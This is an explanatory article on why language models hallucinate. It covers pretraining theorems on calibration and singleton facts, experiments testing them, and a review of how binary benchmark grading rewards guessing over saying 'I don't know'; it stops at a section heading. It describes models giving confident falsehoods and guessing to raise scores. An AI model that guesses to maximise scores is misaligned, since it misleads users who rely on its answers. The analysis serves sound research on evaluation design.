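# Who should fix language-model hallucinations: changing models or changing how they are tested and rewarded

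## Hallucinations and the two kinds of fix

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models, and all sometimes state falsehoods in the same fluent tone as facts. Researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues open *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026) with an example. On 11 November 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", whose initials don't match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none searched the web, abstained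 or asked for context. ChatGPT did say that the letters might mean different things in different contexts, but it didn't suggest that the expansion it gave might not exist.

PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, software that maps the variation between many genomes at once. Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) gave their software this name in *Building pangenome graphs*.

Proposals for reducing errors like these fall into two groups. Some change the model or the software around it, and others change the tests, rankings and other incentives for the companies that build models.

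### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model states as if it were true. Gibberish doesn't count, because nobody would believe it, and neither does a short story that a user asked for. It is less clear whether a wrong answer counts when the model says it is unsure. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) count only confident errors, and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

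The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over the years. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. As models began answering questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors in general.

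Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who works on summaries might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, but someone who works on factual questions would not, because it's true.

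An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the text the user supplied in the prompt. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) gives the example of a source that lists Einstein's birthplace as Ulm and an output that lists it as Berlin. An *extrinsic* hallucination, as the term is used here, contradicts facts about the world outside the prompt, as the three expansions of PGGB did. (In work on summaries, "extrinsic" means only that the source neither supports nor contradicts the claim, which may still be true.) The difference matters for choosing a fix because a web search could have settled what PGGB stands for, but it won't necessarily help a model that misreads its prompt.

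### How developers build and test a model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to get better at predicting the next word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet work well as an assistant.

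In post-training, developers show the base model examples of good answers. Often they also reward the answers they prefer, so that similar answers become more likely. People or programs judge the answers, depending on the task. Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions that the model learned from its training text.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. SimpleQA, for example, has 4,326 short factual questions. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by such scores, sometimes averaged over several benchmarks. Most prominent benchmarks use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

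"Anything else" includes abstentions, which are responses that decline to answer, such as "I don't know". Binary grading gives an abstention the same score as a falsehood, and the case for changing the tests starts from this equal scoring.

Calibration means that confidence matches how often the answer is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster, an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid. She is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for her other forecasts.

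A model's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help identify its wrong answers. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It lacks what they call discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. In their simulation of a well-calibrated model that got a quarter of its answers wrong, abstaining often enough to reduce errors to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers.

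### One set of answers, three rates

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, answers 30 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20. Its performance looks quite different on each of three common measures.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 correct out of 100 questions | 50% |
| Error rate | 30 wrong out of 100 questions | 30% |
| AA hallucination rate | 30 wrong out of the 50 questions not answered correctly | 60% |

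Accuracy treats the 20 abstentions the same as the 30 falsehoods. The error rate is closer to what a user cares about, which is how often the model will answer a question with a falsehood. The AA hallucination rate measures how often the model makes something up instead of abstaining when it fails to produce the right answer.

That last measure comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), uses 6,000 difficult questions to measure the problem. It grades some answers as partly correct, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8, and counts these among the questions not answered correctly. The invented example has no partly correct answers.

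A model that answered 90 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and never abstained, would have an AA hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers were false. OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" to mean the error rate, so the model in the table would have a rate of 30% by OpenAI's usage and 60% by Artificial Analysis's.

The gap also appears in real models. In the first results Jackson and colleagues published, xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their AA hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, respectively. Since each failed to give a fully correct answer on 61% of the questions, their error rates were about 39% and 49% of all questions. Over 6,000 questions, GPT-5 would make about 600 more errors than Grok 4, a difference that a ranking by accuracy would not show.

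### Model-side and socio-technical fixes

A model-side fix changes the model or the software around it. During training, developers can filter the data or penalize false outputs. While the model is answering, the software can retrieve documents and pass them to the model with the question, have the model check its own draft, or use an external fact-checker to block any claim it can't confirm. One developer can adopt any of these fixes without asking anybody else.

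A socio-technical fix is a change to scoring rules or other incentives that works only if institutions adopt it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues use the term "socio-technical" narrowly. Their 2025 preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, calls hallucination a socio-technical problem because existing benchmarks must change their scoring and the influential leaderboards must adopt the change. A well-designed new hallucination test that no major leaderboard uses would not be enough. The later Nature version describes reliability as partly an "evaluation mechanism-design problem". Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people who pursue their own interests still produce the result the designer wants.

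Other researchers use the word much more broadly. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) separates three layers at which to evaluate a system, using false output as its example. Testing the system alone can show how likely it is to produce a falsehood. Whether the falsehood misleads anyone depends on who uses the system, where, and how the product presents its output. Whether it damages public knowledge depends on broader conditions, such as whether institutions exist to check facts.

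Some evidence suggests that the middle layer deserves the attention. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews a medical study in which members of the public who had help from leading models identified the relevant conditions less often than the same models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary resources. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that disclaimers help. A notice that any answer may need checking doesn't show users which ones do, and users may not check even when warned. They are even less likely to check when an organization promotes its assistant as reliable.

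In the wide sense of the term, socio-technical measures include a hospital's rule that a doctor must confirm every output and a legal rule that makes a company pay for its chatbot's errors. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, distinguishes the providers who supply a model, the integrators who build products on it, the deployers who put those products into use, and the overseers.

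Training rewards sit on the border between the two kinds of fix. During post-training, a developer decides how many points a correct answer, a wrong answer and an abstention earn. Changing those numbers is a model-side fix by the definition above, because the developer can do it alone and it alters the model itself. But the developer's reasons for choosing particular numbers come largely from outside. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize for benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. A company that trains its model to abstain more may see its accuracy fall on every leaderboard that uses binary grading. An experiment can show whether a new reward reduces hallucinations, but not whether any company would want to release the resulting model.

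### Three questions inside "responsibility"

Being "responsible" for hallucinations can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguishes being a cause of something, having a role that comes with tasks and duties, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. For hallucinations, it helps to ask separately what causes the error, who can prevent it, and who must answer for the harm.

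Suppose a biologist asks an assistant about PGGB and copies a false expansion of the acronym into a grant application. The causes might include training data with little about genomics software, post-training that favored answering over abstaining, a search tool that was not turned on, and the biologist's haste. Porter and colleagues would count all of these, because the test they suggest requires only that a cause be a necessary part of some set of conditions that together are enough to bring about the result. It need not be the only cause or the most important one. So proof that either pretraining or benchmarks contributed to an error would not rule out the other as a cause. OpenAI is careful to write that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations but that most of them encourage guessing.

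People who did not cause an error may still be able to prevent it or others like it. The people who run a leaderboard did not write the false expansion, but they may be able to change the answers to thousands of later questions. The biologist could have checked this one answer but can do nothing about anyone else's. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be practically achievable for whoever holds it. A duty to verify everything will often fail that condition, since many people consult an assistant because they don't know the answer.

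Only people and institutions can answer for the harm hallucinations cause. In the framework of Porter and colleagues, an AI system can be a cause, but it cannot bear legal or moral responsibility because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Philosophers call the next difficulty the problem of many hands: so many actors shape the outcome that it is very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any one of them. Courts have begun to decide who is liable, and the party that pays need not be the one that caused the error or was best placed to prevent it. But liability and prevention are still connected, because, as Chaturvedi and colleagues observe, nobody can require an organization to explain or correct an output that it has no means of recognizing as wrong.

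### The dispute

The main disagreement is over what causes hallucinations and how to prevent them. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable in a base model, but that hallucinations persist in finished assistants largely because accuracy scores reward guessing. They accept that retrieval and other model-side fixes help, but they also want the main benchmarks to change. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reply that the cause is the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. They argue that a transformer continues patterns of words and has no internal means of detecting that a fact is missing. In their view, incentives can change the style of its answers but not fix the underlying problem, and the remedy is an external system that checks claims and forces abstention. Yona and colleagues argue that models cannot separate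 their right answers from their wrong ones well enough, and that providers are often unwilling to give up as many correct answers as strict abstention would require. They propose that models keep answering but express uncertainty where it exists.

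## How pretraining produces confident errors

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and many facts in text are unpredictable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole sentences like this on its own will mostly describe lunches that never happened, because no rule determines who ate what. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary, as opposed to systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from rules that a model can learn from examples.

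Kalai and colleagues later extended this work to errors of every kind. They proved that if a calibrated model is bad at recognizing valid texts, it must also write false ones.

### The "is it valid?" test

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts, V, and texts that contain at least one falsehood, E. The number of texts in each set is |V| and |E|. The training data come from a probability distribution p over all these texts. Kalai and colleagues assume ideal data, so p gives every text in E a probability of zero. Pretraining produces a model, p̂, which is another distribution over the same texts. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

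The "is it valid?" (IIV) problem is to classify each text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts are valid ones drawn from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. It labels a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. A model that produced only errors, all equally often, would give each one a probability of exactly 1/|E|. The share of wrong labels is err_iiv.

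Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last symbol, δ (delta), measures one kind of miscalibration. Let T be the set of texts that p̂ puts above the threshold of 1/|E|. Then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, the gap between how often the model generates texts in T and how often the training distribution does. (The theorem numbers here follow the Nature paper. In the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, this result is Corollary 1, and Nature's Theorems 2, 3 and 4 are Theorems 1, 2 and 3.)

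The factor of 2 arises in both ways the classifier can fail. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. The second is rejecting valid texts. Suppose the rejected valid texts make up 30% of what p produces, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, texts below the threshold must also make up 30% of the model's output. Valid texts can account for very little of that, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of 1/|E| or less. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be errors.

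A single unknown birthday shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose a model has no information about when someone was born and assigns a probability of 1/365 to each of 365 dates. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all and δ is zero. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

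Suppose the model always answers "1 March", and this is wrong. Then δ is 1 and the bound drops to zero, although every answer is false. A model with a large δ can be free of errors under the bound, but a large δ doesn't guarantee that it is.

Theorem 2 extends the result to models that respond to prompts. It has the same form, but replaces |V|/|E| with the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong responses to any prompt.

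### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Developers pretrain models by minimizing cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts x, where p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to x. The penalty is large when the model assigns a training text a low probability. Suppose a model generates texts from some set T 70% of the time, but they make up only 60% of the training distribution. Shifting a little probability from T to the other texts will then lower the loss.

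Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, derive this in a few lines. Multiply the probability of every text in T by 1 + α, then rescale so that all the probabilities again add up to 1. The loss changes by

log(1 + α·p̂(T)) − p(T)·log(1 + α)

At α = 0, the slope of this expression is p̂(T) − p(T), whose absolute value is δ. The slope is zero when the loss is at a minimum, so δ must also be zero. This assumes that the model can make such a simple adjustment, which is a mild requirement for a large network.

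A small δ is easy to achieve. Even a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

Measurements of related forms of calibration support the argument. Kalai and Vempala reprint an OpenAI chart showing that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam, though they caution that this differs from calibration over whole generated statements. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) covers more models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Reasoning before answering made them poorly calibrated on mathematics problems, and post-training can also harm calibration.

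Some models never make errors, but their δ can be large. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything has a δ close to 1 if that phrase is rare in the training data. A model that only repeats its training texts also makes no errors. But suppose that 20% of what p produces consists of valid texts missing from the training sample. The model then gives 100% of its probability to the training texts, while p gives them 80%, so δ is 0.2. The model's cross-entropy loss is also infinite, because it gives zero probability to texts that do occur.

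### Why clean data and abstentions are not enough

The proof assumes error-free data and counts abstentions as valid, so a corpus with no errors and plenty of "I don't know" would not necessarily solve the problem. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses is still only about 0.5%.

Abstentions in the corpus teach a pretrained model how often people abstain, not when the model itself should. People who write "I don't know" are reporting gaps in their own knowledge, which differ from the model's. In their supplement, Kalai and colleagues describe a perfectly calibrated learning method that shows this. If a person's birthday was in the training data, the method never gives a wrong date. For anybody else, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the training distribution for that question,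 and otherwise picks a date at random. If 90% of the responses in that distribution give a date, the method gives one 90% of the time, even though it has never seen the correct date.

Real training data also contain falsehoods, and models repeat some of them. Unusual prompts can cause errors too. Kalai and Vempala suggest a prompt that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true continuation except a retraction, and such retractions are rare in ordinary text.

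### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts, the error rate depends on how much the training data left out. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. If a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in the catch, the Good–Turing estimate is that the next butterfly has about a 20% chance of belonging to a new species. This is because a butterfly picked at random from the 1,000 has a 20% chance of belonging to a species not found among the other 999.

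Kalai and Vempala applied the estimate to facts in training data, and Theorem 3 in the Nature paper adds prompts and abstentions. It assumes that each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. For any learning algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

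err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| now stands for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question.

Training cannot depend on answers that were absent from the data, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were chosen after training ended. Whatever probabilities the model has learned, its IIV classifier will on average be wrong half of the time on these questions. The factor of 2 from the earlier theorems doubles that half to give the full share of questions whose answers were missing from the data, which the singleton rate estimates.

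Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them, but the full formula guarantees a lower minimum. The table uses a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per birthday, and a δ of zero. Its last column gives the theorem's upper limit for the calibrated method described above, which also holds with 99% probability.

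| Training examples (N) | Guaranteed minimum error rate | Upper limit for the calibrated method |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | none (the formula is negative) | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The often quoted 20% therefore applies only to very large datasets, and even there the guarantee levels off at 19.5%, because the term 2/364 does not shrink as the dataset grows. The phrase "20% of birthday facts" is also slightly imprecise, because the singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of distinct facts. If a dataset mentioned Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 obscure birthdays once each, its singleton rate would be 20%, even though 20 of its 21 facts were singletons. Similarly, err is the error rate when questions come up as often as they do in the training data, so users who ask mainly about obscure people should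 expect more errors.

Nearly every country's capital appears many times in a large corpus, so the singleton rate is close to zero and the bound doesn't guarantee any errors, and in practice models rarely get capitals wrong. Much of the information in obituaries and town meeting minutes appears nowhere else, so its singleton rate is high. Collecting more text doesn't necessarily lower the singleton rate, because new text brings new one-off facts. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many natural datasets a constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicates from their corpora, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

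### Testing the singleton account

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on datasets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They started with bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a record from the film database IMDb, listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They trained every model on 10,000 records, had it generate 10,000 more, and counted the false ones. As the singleton rate went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Hallucination rates below the singleton rate are consistent with the theory because its bound subtracts miscalibration, which also increased as the singleton rate rose.

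Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies with details such as birth date, college and employer. Datasets with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations. They also deliberately worsened a model's calibration. Using data with a singleton rate of about 28%, they trained the smallest T5 model normally for two thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, whereas ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

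The 40% reduction did not carry over to the GPT-2 models, where the same late repetition increased hallucinations and repetition at the start of training reduced them by only 8–10%. GPT-2's design is closer than T5's to that of today's chat assistants. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the experiment fine-tuned them on formulaic text instead of pretraining them on a web-scale corpus. Because the exact coefficients varied so much between models, Miao and Kearns make claims only about the direction of each effect. The journal lists Kalai and Vempala, whose theory the paper tests, as the paper's reviewers.

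Evidence from real corpora is less controlled but supports the same conclusion. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that models hallucinated less often, on average, when a prompt's wording was more frequent in their pretraining corpus.

### Errors from poor models

Some errors have nothing to do with missing facts. A model may be unable to represent a pattern, however many examples it sees. Theorem 4 covers questions with exactly one right answer among C choices and no option to abstain:

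err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve. The formula contains no δ, so the bound holds even if the model is miscalibrated.

Kalai and colleagues use trigram models to show how a model that is too simple for a task makes errors. These models, standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both cases. The best trigram classifier therefore misjudges half of the completions (opt = 1/2), and with two completions to choose from (C = 2), the model must be wrong at least half of the time. More data would not help, but a model that uses more of the preceding words gets both sentences right.

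Kalai and colleagues use letter counting as a modern example. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The researchers assume that the two models had similar training data and conclude that V3 was the worse model for this task.

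Tokens may be only part of the explanation. In *CharBench* (2025), a test of character-level tasks, accuracy depended more on how many times the letter occurred than on how the word was split into tokens. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models scored close to the 33% expected from random guessing, and that the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" regardless of the word. Larger models do better, but some of the improvement may come from training on famous examples. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that leading models correctly count the Rs in "strawberry", but that Gemini failed in November 2025 when an extra R and a distracting parenthesis were added.

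The singleton account has more trouble explaining invented references. Authors publicize their work, so a paper's title tends to appear on personal web pages, on CVs and in other papers. Few references should therefore be singletons, and Kalai and colleagues admit that this would lead one to expect few errors, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. The theorem allows for this because it sets only a minimum error rate, but something else must be causing these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

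*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) provides some evidence about how often a model must see a reference to reproduce it accurately. Niimi had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 by hand. Nineteen did not exist. Among the other 81, the details were more accurate for papers with more citations (a correlation of 0.75 on a logarithmic scale), and they became nearly word-perfect only above about 1,000 citations. If citations are a fair proxy for appearances in the training data, seeing a reference twice is far from enough. However, the test used a finished assistant rather than a model with only pretraining, and the prompt required five papers with no explanation, which left little room to abstain.

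Limited memory could explain why models still get repeated facts wrong. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, consider a model that must classify claims as true or false but has too little memory to store every fact perfectly. They assume that the data is perfect and that every true fact appeared in training. They prove that when true facts are rare among plausible claims, the most efficient use of memory under a cross-entropy loss is to assign high confidence to all the true facts and the same high confidence to some false ones. They found this tendency in small transformers trained on random strings and in pretrained models fine-tuned on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The proof covers classifying claims, not generating them, but it suggests why a model can be as confident in an invented reference as in a real one.

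### What developers can change at this stage

Developers control this stage because they choose the training texts, how often to repeat them, and the design of the model. A better model can remove errors such as miscounted letters. Cleaner data can remove falsehoods that the model would otherwise copy, but not the errors covered by Theorem 3, which arise even when the data are perfect.

Das and Srivastava (2026) argue in *Innovation* that more data alone won't remove these errors either. They define innovation as the probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. Using Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. In this framework, a model must stick to its training data to avoid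 falsehoods reliably.

The assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible suits birthdays, but it is far too pessimistic for science, where existing knowledge makes some guesses better than others. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. They trained models on datasets with different singleton rates, then had them propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects. The models trained on more singletons made more correct predictions of results that appeared after their knowledge cutoffs. Filtering out one-off facts might therefore reduce a model's hallucinations but also its ability to make discoveries.

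These limits apply to calibrated pretrained models. Under the bound, a finished assistant can abstain more often than its training text did, but this increases δ. As a counterexample to claims that hallucinations are unavoidable in every language model, Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates. It uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. In a talk presenting their work, Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero.

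## How accuracy scores reward guessing

Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise be wrong, but this may lower its benchmark scores. Under binary grading, abstentions and wrong answers both score 0, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is a major reason why assistants still hallucinate after post-training. Their short proof about scores is hard to dispute, but their claim about how scores shape models is much harder to test.

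### Why abstaining never gets the best score

Observation 1 in the Nature paper is that under binary grading, abstaining can never have the highest expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This assumes that the question has a finite number of plausible responses, including some abstentions, and that at least one of the other responses is correct and earns the point. The test-taker knows that the grading is binary but not which responses are correct.

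To see why, suppose that n of the responses are not abstentions. At least one of them is correct, so the probabilities that the test-taker assigns to them must add up to at least 1 (or more, if several could be correct). At least one response must therefore have a probability of 1/n or more. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so the response's expected score equals its probability of being correct. That score may be tiny, but it is higher than the 0 points that an abstention earns.

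A model that guesses people's birthdays at random from 365 dates would get about 27 of 10,000 questions right and 9,973 wrong. Its accuracy would be 0.27%, while a model that abstained every time would score 0%. Binary grading also favors false precision. In their preprint, Kalai and colleagues contrast the answer "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn". The vaguer answer is more likely to be true, but a grader that requires a date won't give it a point.

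The proof assumes that some answer other than abstaining is correct, that abstaining scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, and that the test-taker maximizes its expected score. Test designers can break the first assumption by writing questions whose correct answer is "I don't know". For example, BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. Designers can break the second assumption by deducting points for errors or giving some credit for abstaining, so that a model with low confidence scores higher by abstaining.

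The assumption about maximizing the score concerns the test-taker's behavior. It applies to a language model only if something pushes the model toward high scores, such as training or a developer's choice of which version to release.

More capable models have the same incentive to guess. The proof doesn't depend on how a model finds its answers, so it also applies to models that search the web. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scores still reward guessing whenever a search finds nothing conclusive. For example, a search can't find a birthday that nobody has published.

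"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares two models with the same knowledge. When unsure, Model A abstains and Model B guesses instead. Suppose A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the other 40. B gives the same 60 correct answers, guesses on the other 40, and gets 4 of those right. B scores 64% for accuracy and A scores 60%, even though B gave 36 false answers and A gave none.

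### Ten influential benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Two of them collected existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities, from Stanford University, used five, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, used six. Three benchmarks appeared on both, so the two leaderboards had eight different benchmarks between them. The other two leaderboards covered one benchmark each, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which brought the total to ten. Google and OpenAI had also reported results on several of the ten when they released models.

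| Benchmark | Task | What earns credit | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Correct option | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Correct option | None |
| IFEval | Precise writing instructions | Compliance with the instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| WildBench | Real requests from chatbot users | Rating by language models, from 1 to 10 | Partial |
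| BBH | 23 tasks from the BigBench collection | Correct option or exact match | None |
| MATH (level 5) | Competition mathematics | Answer equivalent to the reference | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning | Correct option | None |
| SWE-bench | Real software problems from GitHub | Code that passes the tests | None |
| HLE | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Correct option or equivalent answer | None |

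WildBench is the only one of these benchmarks that gives any credit for an abstention. Its rubric assigns 3 or 4 to a poor response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues infer this from the rubric's wording and don't report how the judges rated actual abstentions.

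Multiple-choice tests reward blind guessing the most. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, points out that a random guess earns an average of 0.25 points on MMLU, the four-option predecessor of MMLU-Pro, so a model can benefit without knowing anything. On tests that require a written answer, guessing beats abstaining only if the model has some chance of producing the right answer.

Grading mistakes can reward false answers. Seven of the ten benchmarks in the table have an answer key or a reference answer that could be wrong. Ravikumar cites an audit of MMLU that found errors in about 6.5% of questions overall and 57% of those on virology. When the answer key is wrong, a model gets the point for repeating the error but not for abstaining. Language models used as judges also sometimes accept long, incorrect answers to mathematics problems.

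Kalai and colleagues found that nine out of ten evaluations give no credit for "I don't know", but they chose prominent leaderboards, not a random sample. HELM's full collection has hundreds of evaluations, and a few, like BBQ, accept that answer. Abstaining also doesn't make sense on every test. One IFEval task asks for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words and without commas, and a model that replied "I don't know" would fail to do the task. The review is most relevant to tests of knowledge and reasoning, such as GPQA and HLE, where a model can be unsure of the answer.

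### What replaced them by late 2026

Most of the ten evaluations have lost influence since the review. Hugging Face's leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page, which hosts the HLE leaderboard, describes MMLU and GPQA as no longer strong signals of progress, because leading models match or exceed human performance on them. The nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis' current index, listed in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, include none of the ten in their original form. The company now classes GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), MMLU-Pro and the original HLE as legacy evaluations.

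HLE remains the most influential of the ten. Scale Labs still adds new models to its leaderboard, and a refined version called HLE-Diamond counts for 10% of the Artificial Analysis index. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Its prompt asks the model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. A language model then compares the answer with the reference answer, and the benchmark score is the share of correct answers. The stated confidence doesn't affect the benchmark score. An abstention and a wrong answer given with 100% confidence both score 0.

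The original Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) leaderboard publishes a calibration error for most models, but Scale Labs ranks them by accuracy. Two of the top three models have nearly the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Scale Labs ranks them as tied because the difference in calibration doesn't count toward the ranking.

Ranking models by calibration error would not solve the problem either. Kalai and colleagues note that a model could get every answer wrong, report 0% confidence each time, and have a calibration error of zero. A model that got every answer right but reported 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error. Calibration error can also shrink while a model's reported confidence stays the same. A model that always reports 90% confidence is off by 80 points when 10% of its answers are right, but by 40 points when 50% are right.

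Many of the newer tests are also all-or-nothing. GDP.pdf, which Artificial Analysis (2026) added to the index in September, consists of questions about long documents and gives credit for a task only if the response meets every criterion. A response therefore fails whether the model leaves out a required detail because it is unsure or invents that detail. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test that counts for another 10% of the index, gives credit only when a program passes every check.

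AA-Omniscience is the main exception. Its accuracy score makes up 10% of the index, and a separate component with a weight of 5% rewards models for a low AA hallucination rate. HLE's successor still treats abstentions the old way, but the index as a whole now distinguishes between abstaining and being wrong.

### Guessing on SimpleQA

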